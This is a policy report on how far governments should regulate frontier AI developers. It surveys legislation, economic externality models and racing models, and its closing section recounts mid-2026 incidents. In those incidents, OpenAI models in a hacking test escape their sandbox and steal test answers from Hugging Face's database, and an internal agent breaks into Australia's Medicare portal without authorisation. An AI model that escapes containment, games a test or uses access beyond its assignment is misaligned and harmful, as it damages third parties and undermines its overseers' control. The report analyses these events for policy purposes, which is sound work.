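# How far government should regulate frontier AI developers

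## Frontier AI developers and the ways a government can regulate them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These models can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, and other businesses build products on them. Laws on fraud, product safety and privacy already apply to these companies, as they do to anyone else. The newer question is whether they also need rules of their own, and how far those rules should control how they train, test and release their models. Legislators have proposed measures ranging from a duty to publish a safety plan to a government power to limit how fast a company's models may improve.

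### The companies, and why they attract rules of their own

The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 roughly represent America's frontier developers. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The list is inexact (Nvidia, for example, earns its money mainly from chips), and it omits foreign companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts the Chinese company DeepSeek among frontier developers and puts the number of American ones at five to ten, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

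The word "frontier" is ambiguous, which matters when a legislature has to define it. Toner and Fist, drawing on workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, distinguished two meanings. Under the first, a frontier model is one that pushes the current limit of what AI can do, so the frontier moves and a company can fall behind it. Under the second, a frontier model is any model above a fixed level of danger, so the group keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the best. They thought the first definition more workable, though they granted that danger is the reason anyone wants to regulate these systems.

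*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, makes the best-known case for singling out these companies. The paper bases this case on three features of the technology. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may not detect them. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly, by release or theft, to people who will remove the developer's safeguards.

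Ball and Ramakrishnan add a reason that concerns the companies more than their models. Some of the worst failures they can imagine come from how a company conducts itself. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or an employee might sabotage the systems meant to keep a model in check. Customers who use the finished product can neither see such failures nor fix them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a lapse in procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, does not usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later. On this view, it makes sense to watch the firm as well as the product. Doing so is also convenient, since government has few people who understand the technology and there are only a few firms to watch.

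Rules for so few companies cannot address every risk from AI. Toner and Fist point out that discrimination by algorithms, disinformation and job losses do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems. If models well behind the frontier became able to help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the leading developers would miss much of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer to it.

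### Five questions inside "how far"

Regulation can be stricter or looser in at least five respects, and a legislature can tighten it in one while loosening it in another, though people often talk as if the only choice were between more regulation and less.

Most statutes begin by defining which companies they bind. A legislature needs a test, called a coverage threshold, that a company can apply to itself. The test might be based on the amount of computation used to train a model or on the company's annual spending on AI research, for which Ball and Ramakrishnan give $1 billion as an example.

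A law must also specify which risks it covers. Frontier proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that causes mass casualties or very large damage, but each sets its own threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set it at mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Other bills aim at everyday harms and so apply to far more people, even if they place only light duties on each company. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, dealt with AI that affects access to jobs, loans and similar things. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to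 write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

Duties also vary in how specific they are. Any company can immediately carry out a duty such as "Publish your safety plan." A duty such as "Run this test and do not release the model if it scores above this level" is far more exact, but it requires a test worth running. In 2023 Toner and Fist judged only the first sort of duty ready to impose, for instance a register on which developers would report the computation, performance and risk management of their largest models. They thought mandatory evaluations and training licences were premature because good practice had not settled, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy burdens might drive developers to build systems that fell outside the regulatory definition. Of the remaining duties, they thought protection against theft was closest to ready, since standards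 from the rest of the software industry already existed. Their assessment is three years old and describes the state of testing at that time.

Some drafters prefer general duties because exact ones go out of date. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute and letting private, government-licensed bodies judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. But someone, perhaps a court, an auditor or an official, must still make the hard decision about what "adequate" means.

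A legislature can set out beforehand what a company must do, in a rule the company can read, or it can give an official discretion to decide each case on its facts. This report uses "bounded rules" to mean published duties with a fixed scope, known triggers and limits on what officials may decide. Detailed intervention is the opposite approach, in which officials direct or approve a developer's particular decisions, often with wide discretion. A power to block any model that seems unacceptably dangerous is close to detailed intervention. Most actual laws fall somewhere between the two, and a legislature can narrow an official's discretion by requiring reasons, setting an expiry date or allowing an appeal.

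The last of the five is timing. A law acts *ex ante* if it applies before harm occurs, as approvals and safety duties do, and *ex post* if it applies afterwards, as lawsuits and damages do. Ex ante duties depend on someone's foresight, while a court acting ex post can use the facts of an actual injury. For catastrophic risks, though, acting ex post means waiting until a catastrophe has happened. A law can do both. SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans in advance and let California's attorney general seek damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to disaster. Ex ante rules also don't have to forbid anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that much of the value of frontier rules, for now, comes from collecting evidence about dangers whose size nobody yet knows.

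None of these five determines how severe a law is. People often confuse severity with discretion, but a severe law can leave officials little discretion. For example, under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have had to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the day it deployed the model. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since revised the bill. According to her office, the penalty for a breach was up to $1 million per violation per day. This duty was strict but bounded, because the company could have worked out from the published text whether the duty applied, when the report was due and how much it stood to lose, and no official would have had to approve the model. Officials would still have exercised some judgment in writing the criteria for when a modified model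 needs a new report. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) records that Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, promised developers "clear rules of the road", but such rules could still be severe.

The White House accord, by contrast, is lenient. Its six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the January date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. But the dates came from a meeting between the companies and a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, rather than from a published rule. In October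 the same task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies have to ask the officials what would count as such a failure.

### The instruments

Governments have seven main instruments to choose from. In rough order of intrusiveness they are:

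1. Under liability, courts make a developer pay the people whom its models injure.
2. With insurance, a developer buys cover against such claims, by choice or because the law obliges it to, and the insurer charges more for greater risk.
3. A law on published safety plans obliges a developer to write down how it assesses and limits severe risks, to make the plan public and to follow it.
4. In an audit, an outside body checks whether the developer has kept to its plan, or whether the plan is good enough.
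5. Under supervision, officials keep a continuing watch on the company, demand information and use their own judgment about what needs to change, as bank examiners do.
6. Where the law requires approval before release, a developer may not offer a model until the government, or a body acting for it, has agreed.
7. Prohibition forbids a kind of model or a line of research altogether.

The order follows how far the state intervenes in a company's decisions and is a poor guide to expense, since a single damages award could cost a developer more than many years of audits. The order is also rough, because a narrow ban, such as one on an especially dangerous experiment, may leave a company freer than daily supervision would. Ball and Ramakrishnan place the regulation of nuclear power stations at the far end of what AI developers might face. It combines several of these instruments: a licence for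 each site, continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and compulsory training for operators.

### Two opposing arguments

Supporters of clear and limited law argue that a company can invest with some confidence when it knows its duties in advance, and that if it is otherwise free to experiment, it will learn things about safety and usefulness that no official knows beforehand. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafts a federal statute along these lines. It would require transparency from frontier developers, rely on the common law (the judge-made rules under which injured people sue), and set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulation. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, adds that national controls cannot bind developers in other countries, so heavy rules at home may put those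 developers ahead.

One argument for regulation is that a developer collects the revenue from a more capable model but bears only part of the cost if the model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers or make a weapon. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to an activity and that its price does not reflect. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take more risk than everyone else would want. Anderljung and colleagues say the purpose of guardrails is to prevent excessive externalities, and they conclude that self-regulation is unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. They argue that government has to help set safety standards, see what developers are doing and make them comply.

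### Where the law stands

The European Union has gone furthest in legislation. It enacted its AI Act in 2024, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

The United States has no federal frontier-safety statute, but California, New York and Illinois have their own. Koonin recounts that President Biden ordered agencies in 2023 to develop standards for AI, and that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Trump issued another order in December 2025 that sought to override, or preempt, state AI laws, and in March 2026 his administration urged Congress to set one national standard. A June 2026 order created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order expressly rules out being read as a licensing requirement.

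In practice, though, the government restricted particular models that same month. At the end of September, Duball still described the American approach as self-regulatory. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to license frontier models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both descriptions are partly right, because the companies' safety pledges are voluntary, but the companies are no longer completely free to release models.

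Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills as of December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders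 to halt a model almost at once. None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, although the first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, would have barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

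## The externality argument for regulation

The claim that developers need rules because strangers bear part of their risks applies an old argument about ordinary industry. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) distinguishes two measures of what an investment yields. The private net product is what the investor gets, and the social net product is what everybody gets, including the investor, minus any damage. Industrialists generally care only about the private net product. If the two are equal for the last pound invested, self-interest sends money where it does the most good. Otherwise, some state interference may raise national income.

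Private and social returns differ when someone serving a paying customer also helps or harms a third person, who neither pays for the help nor is compensated for the harm. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the next farm. A factory spoils a residential street. The drink trade makes extra police and prisons necessary but does not pay for them. Buyer and seller cannot fix this by changing their contract, because the injured person is not a party to it. Pigou therefore proposes that the state tax harmful activities or subsidize helpful ones. It may also need to take direct control where many people's decisions affect one another, as in the layout of a town. Economists now call a charge equal to the harm a Pigouvian tax.

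AI easily fits this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm, and it concludes that companies may have too little incentive to reduce such harms. Frontier rules mostly concern catastrophes that may never happen, unlike factory smoke, which is visible and steady. A developer controls the probability of a catastrophe, so the useful comparison is between the level of precaution a developer would choose and the level everyone together would choose.

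### How much precaution a developer buys

A small model makes the comparison exact. A developer spends x on safety, which covers testing, security and any revenue it gives up by releasing later. The probability of catastrophe falls as x rises, with diminishing returns:

p(x) = p₀ · exp(−x/k)

Here p₀ is the risk if the developer spends nothing, and k measures how expensive safety is: each further k of spending removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. The catastrophe would do harm H in total. The developer bears a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, lost business and damage to its own people and property. If it looks only at its own costs, it minimises

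x + p(x) · s · H

The developer keeps spending on safety until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. This happens when p(x)·s·H/k = 1, so the developer leaves a risk of k/(sH). Society bears the whole harm (s = 1), so it would leave a risk of k/H. The developer's risk is therefore 1/s times the social optimum, and its spending falls short by k·ln(1/s).

The numbers in the following table are invented. They assume p₀ = 1%, k = $1 billion and H = $5 trillion.

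| Share of harm the developer bears | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (social optimum) | $3.91 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion | $4.91 billion |
| 10% | $1.61 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion | $11.61 billion |
| 2% | nothing | 1% | $50 billion | $50 billion |

In the second row, the developer chooses not to spend a further $2.30 billion, though doing so would have cut total expected harm by $9 billion. This makes financial sense for the developer, because nine-tenths of the benefit would have gone to other people. A 10% share is not especially low, since a tenth of $5 trillion is $500 billion and a company cannot pay out more than it has.

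The dollar figures in the table are worthless as estimates, because nobody has measured k and assumptions about it differ enormously. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses nearly the same curve for society as a whole, except that some of the risk remains however much is spent. It starts from a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years, half of it removable, and finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing it. But it also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, which for the United States makes safety tens of thousands of times more expensive than in the table. The ratio 1/s is more reliable because it does not depend on k, p₀ or H, provided the developer spends something.

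### What a race adds

The model above has a single developer, which can at least take its time. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all the intellectual work that people do. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, though the paper also discusses the leading companies. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, takes nearly the whole prize V. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time that has gone into safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, no matter which of them deployed it. With the loser's share of the prize set at zero, the payoffs are:

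- First to deploy: πV − (1−π)D − I
- Second: −(1−π)D

A player prefers to go first when the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1−π)D appears in both and cancels, so the condition is V > I/π, and the size of the catastrophe, D, has no effect on the decision. A player that deployed only when it expected to gain would wait until V exceeded (I + (1−π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger D makes the region wider.

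Suppose, again with invented numbers, that π is 90%, I is $100 billion and D is $5 trillion. Each player will rush to deploy once the prize reaches $111 billion, even though deployment is not profitable for that player until the prize reaches $667 billion. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it reached $1.22 trillion.

Private liability changes this result because only the first mover pays it, so it does not cancel out. Tan proposes that a player post capital in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. A penalty of 2D would raise the first mover's threshold to the planner's. That is $10 trillion in the example, and Tan accepts that nobody could post such collateral against global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold. In the equations, however, the first mover pays the penalty only if the system proves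 unsafe, while under the proposal it forfeits the deposit for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, the required deposit falls to 2(1−π)D, or $1 trillion here, which is still more than a company could easily set aside. If the players are two companies, even 2D is too little, because it leaves out the losses of everybody who works for neither.

A more basic reason for caution about the main result is the assumption that, if one player holds back, the other deploys at that moment with the same chance of disaster. Restraint then does not reduce the risk, so a larger disaster gives neither player more reason to hold back. If holding back would delay the first deployment, or persuade the rival to hold back too, the size of the disaster, D, would affect the decision. The model shows only that a shared loss will not deter a player who believes the loss is equally likely whatever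 it does.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing that Tan's model combines. In Gan's model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates, which is an externality among the companies. Each also wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. Averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of that difference in risk. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%.

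These figures are illustrative. The 75% risk comes from another group's worked scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies devote half their computing power to research. The model can therefore show what could explain a race of that speed, but not that developers are racing. It also shows why making each company pay for the danger it adds might not be enough, since the reward for arriving first would remain. Gan argues similarly that because September's White House accord lets companies develop as fast as they like, they gain as much from speeding up as before, and the modelled race continues at the same pace. Even if every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the baseline, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

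### Developers would suffer too

One objection to this argument is that people who run AI companies do not want to die either. If a catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else, the developer seems to have the same interest in preventing it.

They differ because the developer has only a share, s, of the total at stake. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so a typical person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. Jones concludes that purely selfish people, who cared nothing for future generations, would usually want everyone together to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. A company with 5,000 employees who each value their lives at $10 million, by contrast, has $50 billion of lives at stake. In the invented example, that is 1% of the total harm, which is too little on its own to justify any safety spending.

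The objection has more force where developers can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper compares two simple patterns, racing and pacing, where pacing means that the leader waits for safety to catch up. Only racing is stable when the risk is low relative to the profits from growth, either pattern can be stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Firms that fear disaster enough may therefore restrain themselves without government intervention, which supports the objection and contrasts with Tan's result.

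Whether a risk counts as high, though, depends on the firms' profits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that can only stop for good. Even if a firm expects its rival to stand still, it continues as long as further development raises its profits proportionally faster than it raises the chance of losing them. For example, it would go ahead with another year's work that added 20% to profits and carried a 5% chance of ending them. The firm's calculation leaves out losses to anyone outside the industry, so it may accept a risk that is reasonable for its shareholders but unacceptable for the people living nearby.

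Self-restraint also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused, as Fudenberg and Koh note at the start of the companion paper. In their model, when risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Both may keep going until disaster is certain if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably reckless. Quicker detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Secrecy also weakens restraint in the September paper, because a firm that can hide its best model until release can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, and so has more reason to break an understanding. Where fear of disaster is already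 strong, firms may therefore lack only reliable information about their rivals, which a government could help to supply without directing anyone's research.

### AI also benefits people who do not pay for it

Pigou's argument applies to benefits as well as harms. He lists investments that help strangers, such as a lighthouse that guides ships whose owners pay no toll, and ranks scientific research as the most important example. Inventors often cannot keep the gains from an improvement, which soon reach the public as lower prices, so on Pigou's reasoning society will get too little of such work unless somebody subsidises it. AI developers can make the same argument, since patients and their families receive most of the benefit if a model helps a laboratory find a treatment. Jones recalls a surprising result from his earlier work that society may do well to accept a relatively large risk to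 get AI if it lowers death rates.

This is a serious objection to slowing AI down, but a weaker one to requiring care, since how much AI to build and how carefully to build it are different decisions. A company may deserve a subsidy for its research and still have a duty to protect the people its work could harm.

The two decisions do conflict when care takes time. Suppose that every dollar a developer spends on safety also delays benefits worth b dollars to outsiders. Society should then minimise (1+b)x + p(x)·H, and would accept a risk of (1+b)k/H. The developer still accepts a risk of k/(sH), which is too high as long as 1 + b is less than 1/s. If the developer bears 10% of the harm, it is too careful only if outsiders lose more than $9 of benefit for each dollar it spends on safety.

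For some measures, b might be that high. Waiting six months to release a model that speeds up medical research could lead to many preventable deaths, while better security on the developer's servers would delay almost nothing. Delay is also worth less if safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime, because their learning is why slowing down reduces risk in Gan's model. Without it, a slower pace means more months of exposure where the danger comes from having powerful models in use. Unpaid benefits are therefore a strong reason to avoid long delays that nobody uses, but hardly a reason to avoid precautions that cause little delay.

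### Bargaining instead of regulation

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argues that when A harms B, protecting B harms A, so economists should ask which harm is worse. He criticizes economists who follow Pigou in asking how to restrain A. He also argues that if bargaining costs nothing, A and B will avoid the worse harm by themselves, whether or not the law makes A liable.

Coase's example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping it. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he refuses. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that. The liability rule affects who ends up richer but not the number of cattle.

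Coase himself calls costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the invented example, another $2.30 billion of safety spending would avert $9 billion of expected harm, so each of 300 million people could pay less than $8 to avoid a loss of $30. Everyone would gain about $22, but that is too little to cover the cost of a contract with each person, and anyone who refused to pay would be protected just as well. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who admires free markets, argues that bargaining gets harder as more people are affected. A bakery can settle with its neighbours over noise, perhaps in free bread, but not with a whole city over dirty air, and AI could endanger people in every country. One reader of the essay adds that bargaining needs secure property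 rights, which an AI takeover might destroy along with the governments that enforce them.

Coase thought government regulation was particularly likely to help where, as with smoke, many people are harmed and private bargaining is expensive. His point about reciprocal harm still matters for AI because the precaution model assumes that only the developer can reduce the risk, when others can sometimes do so more cheaply. For instance, a hospital can update its own computers, but it would have less reason to if a rule made the developer responsible for every attack.

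### Real governments and ideal ones

Harold Demsetz argued in a 1969 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), that showing a market to be imperfect is easy and proves very little. He used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal and treating any difference as a reason for change. He thought the proper comparison was between arrangements that could actually exist. In his view, the nirvana approach was prone to three fallacies: assuming that the grass is greener under another system, forgetting that the other system has costs, and imagining that people could be different.

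Every figure for the "social optimum" in this section assumes a planner who knows p₀, k and H, which a real regulator may not. Suppose a regulator believes the invented figures and orders the developer to spend $3.91 billion, but the true risk without any spending is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred. The expected harm without any spending would then be only $0.5 billion, and safety spending would not be worth its cost even to society. The order would leave society about $3.4 billion worse off than no regulation. But if the regulator's figures are right, it could demand almost three times the ideal spending before the result was as bad as letting a developer with a 10% stake choose its own spending.

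Officials may also have the wrong aims. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that intervention at the frontier could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Pigou himself argues in a later chapter that a market failure creates only a *prima facie* case for intervention. He says it is not enough to contrast private enterprise with "the best adjustment that economists in their studies can imagine", because public authorities are open to ignorance, pressure from interest groups and corruption. His remedy was the expert commission, whose members would serve long terms, know the industry and be mostly free of electoral pressure. He believed such bodies had made useful intervention possible where it would once have failed.

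Demsetz's rule also applies to opponents of regulation, who have to compare a real regulator with limited knowledge to real developers, who also have limited knowledge and who gain from the risks they take. The Conversable Economist post does not claim that every policy will fail, and it treats the textbook model of market failure as a starting point. A legislature that takes the warning seriously will prefer duties that do little damage if officials have misjudged the risk, and will want better evidence about that risk before imposing duties that could do a lot of damage.

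### What kind of action the argument supports

If a developer bears a small share of a large harm, and private bargains cannot make up the difference, government has a reason to act. The argument does not establish how it should act. In the precaution model, government can raise s, so that the developer pays for more of the harm, or require a level of x directly. Raising s leaves the developer to find the cheapest way of becoming safer. Requiring a level of x works even if the developer could never pay for the harm, but officials must know which precautions are worth their cost.

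Raising s is harder in practice than in the formula. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, say the difficulties with taxing AI include measurement, activity that moves out of the tax's reach, and the question of who finally pays. A tax on catastrophic risk would need an agreed estimate of the risk, and a developer that disagreed with the estimate might change its behaviour very little. Liability can also fail to increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI system and the businesses that build on it. Making the supplier liable for accidents gives it a direct reason to want more spent on safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the costs involved. In one case, the supplier charges higher fees and neither safety nor profits change.

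The racing models support a different remedy, because part of the problem in them is that no company wants to slow down alone. Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Such a rule could be strict but bounded, such as a limit fixed in advance that applies equally to every frontier developer.

The externality argument therefore does not by itself justify detailed intervention. Officials must also be able to judge a developer's particular decisions well enough to improve on both its own choices and a published rule. Pigou thought this was true of town planning, where each building affects the others and somebody has to look at the whole. He compared leaving a town to separate speculators with letting a different artist paint each square inch of a picture. Frontier AI may be similar if the danger depends on how several companies' models interact,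 or if it changes faster than a legislature can rewrite its rules. Someone who wants officials to approve individual models has to show that it is similar, and a large gap between private and social cost is not enough.

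## Harm to outsiders so far and estimates of what could follow

The externality argument assumes that frontier AI seriously harms, or could seriously harm, people who neither build nor buy it. Two incidents in mid-2026 help test that assumption. In each, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers on its own) broke into the systems of an organisation that had nothing to do with the agent's work.

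### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to be almost cut off from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

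*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) dates the escape to 9 July and the breach to 11 July. Fortune (2026) reported from a security conference that OpenAI staff have since traced the incident's origins to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model.

The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company was still checking whether the breach had exposed customer or partner data. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to help analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face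 used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

OpenAI later found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and had used two of those accounts to relay traffic or store data.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team had noticed the activity independently, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies' teams spoke.

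As far as is publicly known, each company bore its own costs. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build defences. He did not sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that at the end of July OpenAI had committed to neither request, though it had given Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme. The $100 million does not measure the damage, because Delangue wanted it for defence in general, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the company's own losses.

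Some experts dispute that the agent went "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who says it was asked to do something and did it by cheating. Other researchers blame OpenAI for setting up the test environment badly. According to The Next Web, this distinction decides what OpenAI owes, since a company that made a mistake owes an apology rather than a fund. The distinction matters less to the externality argument, because Hugging Face had the same cleanup to do either way. It does affect how often such incidents will happen, because a careful company can stop repeating a configuration mistake more easily than it can change how its models pursue a goal.

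After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some tests connected to the internet.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in parliament. Woodward's reading fits this incident less well than the first, because the agent's assignment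 did not include breaking into computers.

OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that its agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems.

The breach took place on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 55 of those days, because it found it only when looking back through what it called "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Canberra. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and concedes that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

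The notice was an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it the next day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. When the agency's specialists checked the portal in mid-September, the flaw was still there. The late notice added to the risk the breach posed to outsiders, because for nearly three months anybody else who found the flaw could have used it while the agency had no reason to look.

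OpenAI apologised at the end of September and promised an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator.

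### The work that falls on defenders

Most of the people harmed by AI hacking will never suffer a breach, but they will spend money and time to avoid one. How much they need to spend depends on what attackers can do.

According to OpenAI, tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are getting better at sustaining long hacking operations with many steps. The institute runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, so the results do not establish whether a model could do the same to a real company. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face breach that it could, and expects such incidents to become more common.

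Defenders can still stop such an attack. Hugging Face did, but only after the intruder had spent a weekend moving through several of its internal clusters. AI also helped the company's staff work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, an expense that continues long after the breach is over.

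AI is also speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software that an attacker could use. Attackers exploit only a small share of those found, but defenders can't be sure in advance which ones those will be, so they have to assess many more as the number grows.

Still, not all of this work counts as harm done by AI developers. When a friendly researcher finds a flaw and a programmer fixes it, attackers can no longer use it. In October the Australian government took several websites down for urgent repairs, after security researchers had used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. This burdened agencies and the people who rely on those sites, but it may have prevented an attack. Whoever wrote the software had also created the weaknesses, and AI made everyone deal with them sooner. An AI developer's fair share of the burden is therefore hard to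 work out, but it is surely less than the whole.

### How people estimate the chance of a catastrophe

Frontier AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale the statutes describe, so forecasters cannot estimate the frequency of such disasters from past cases. They use three other methods, all of which rely heavily on judgment.

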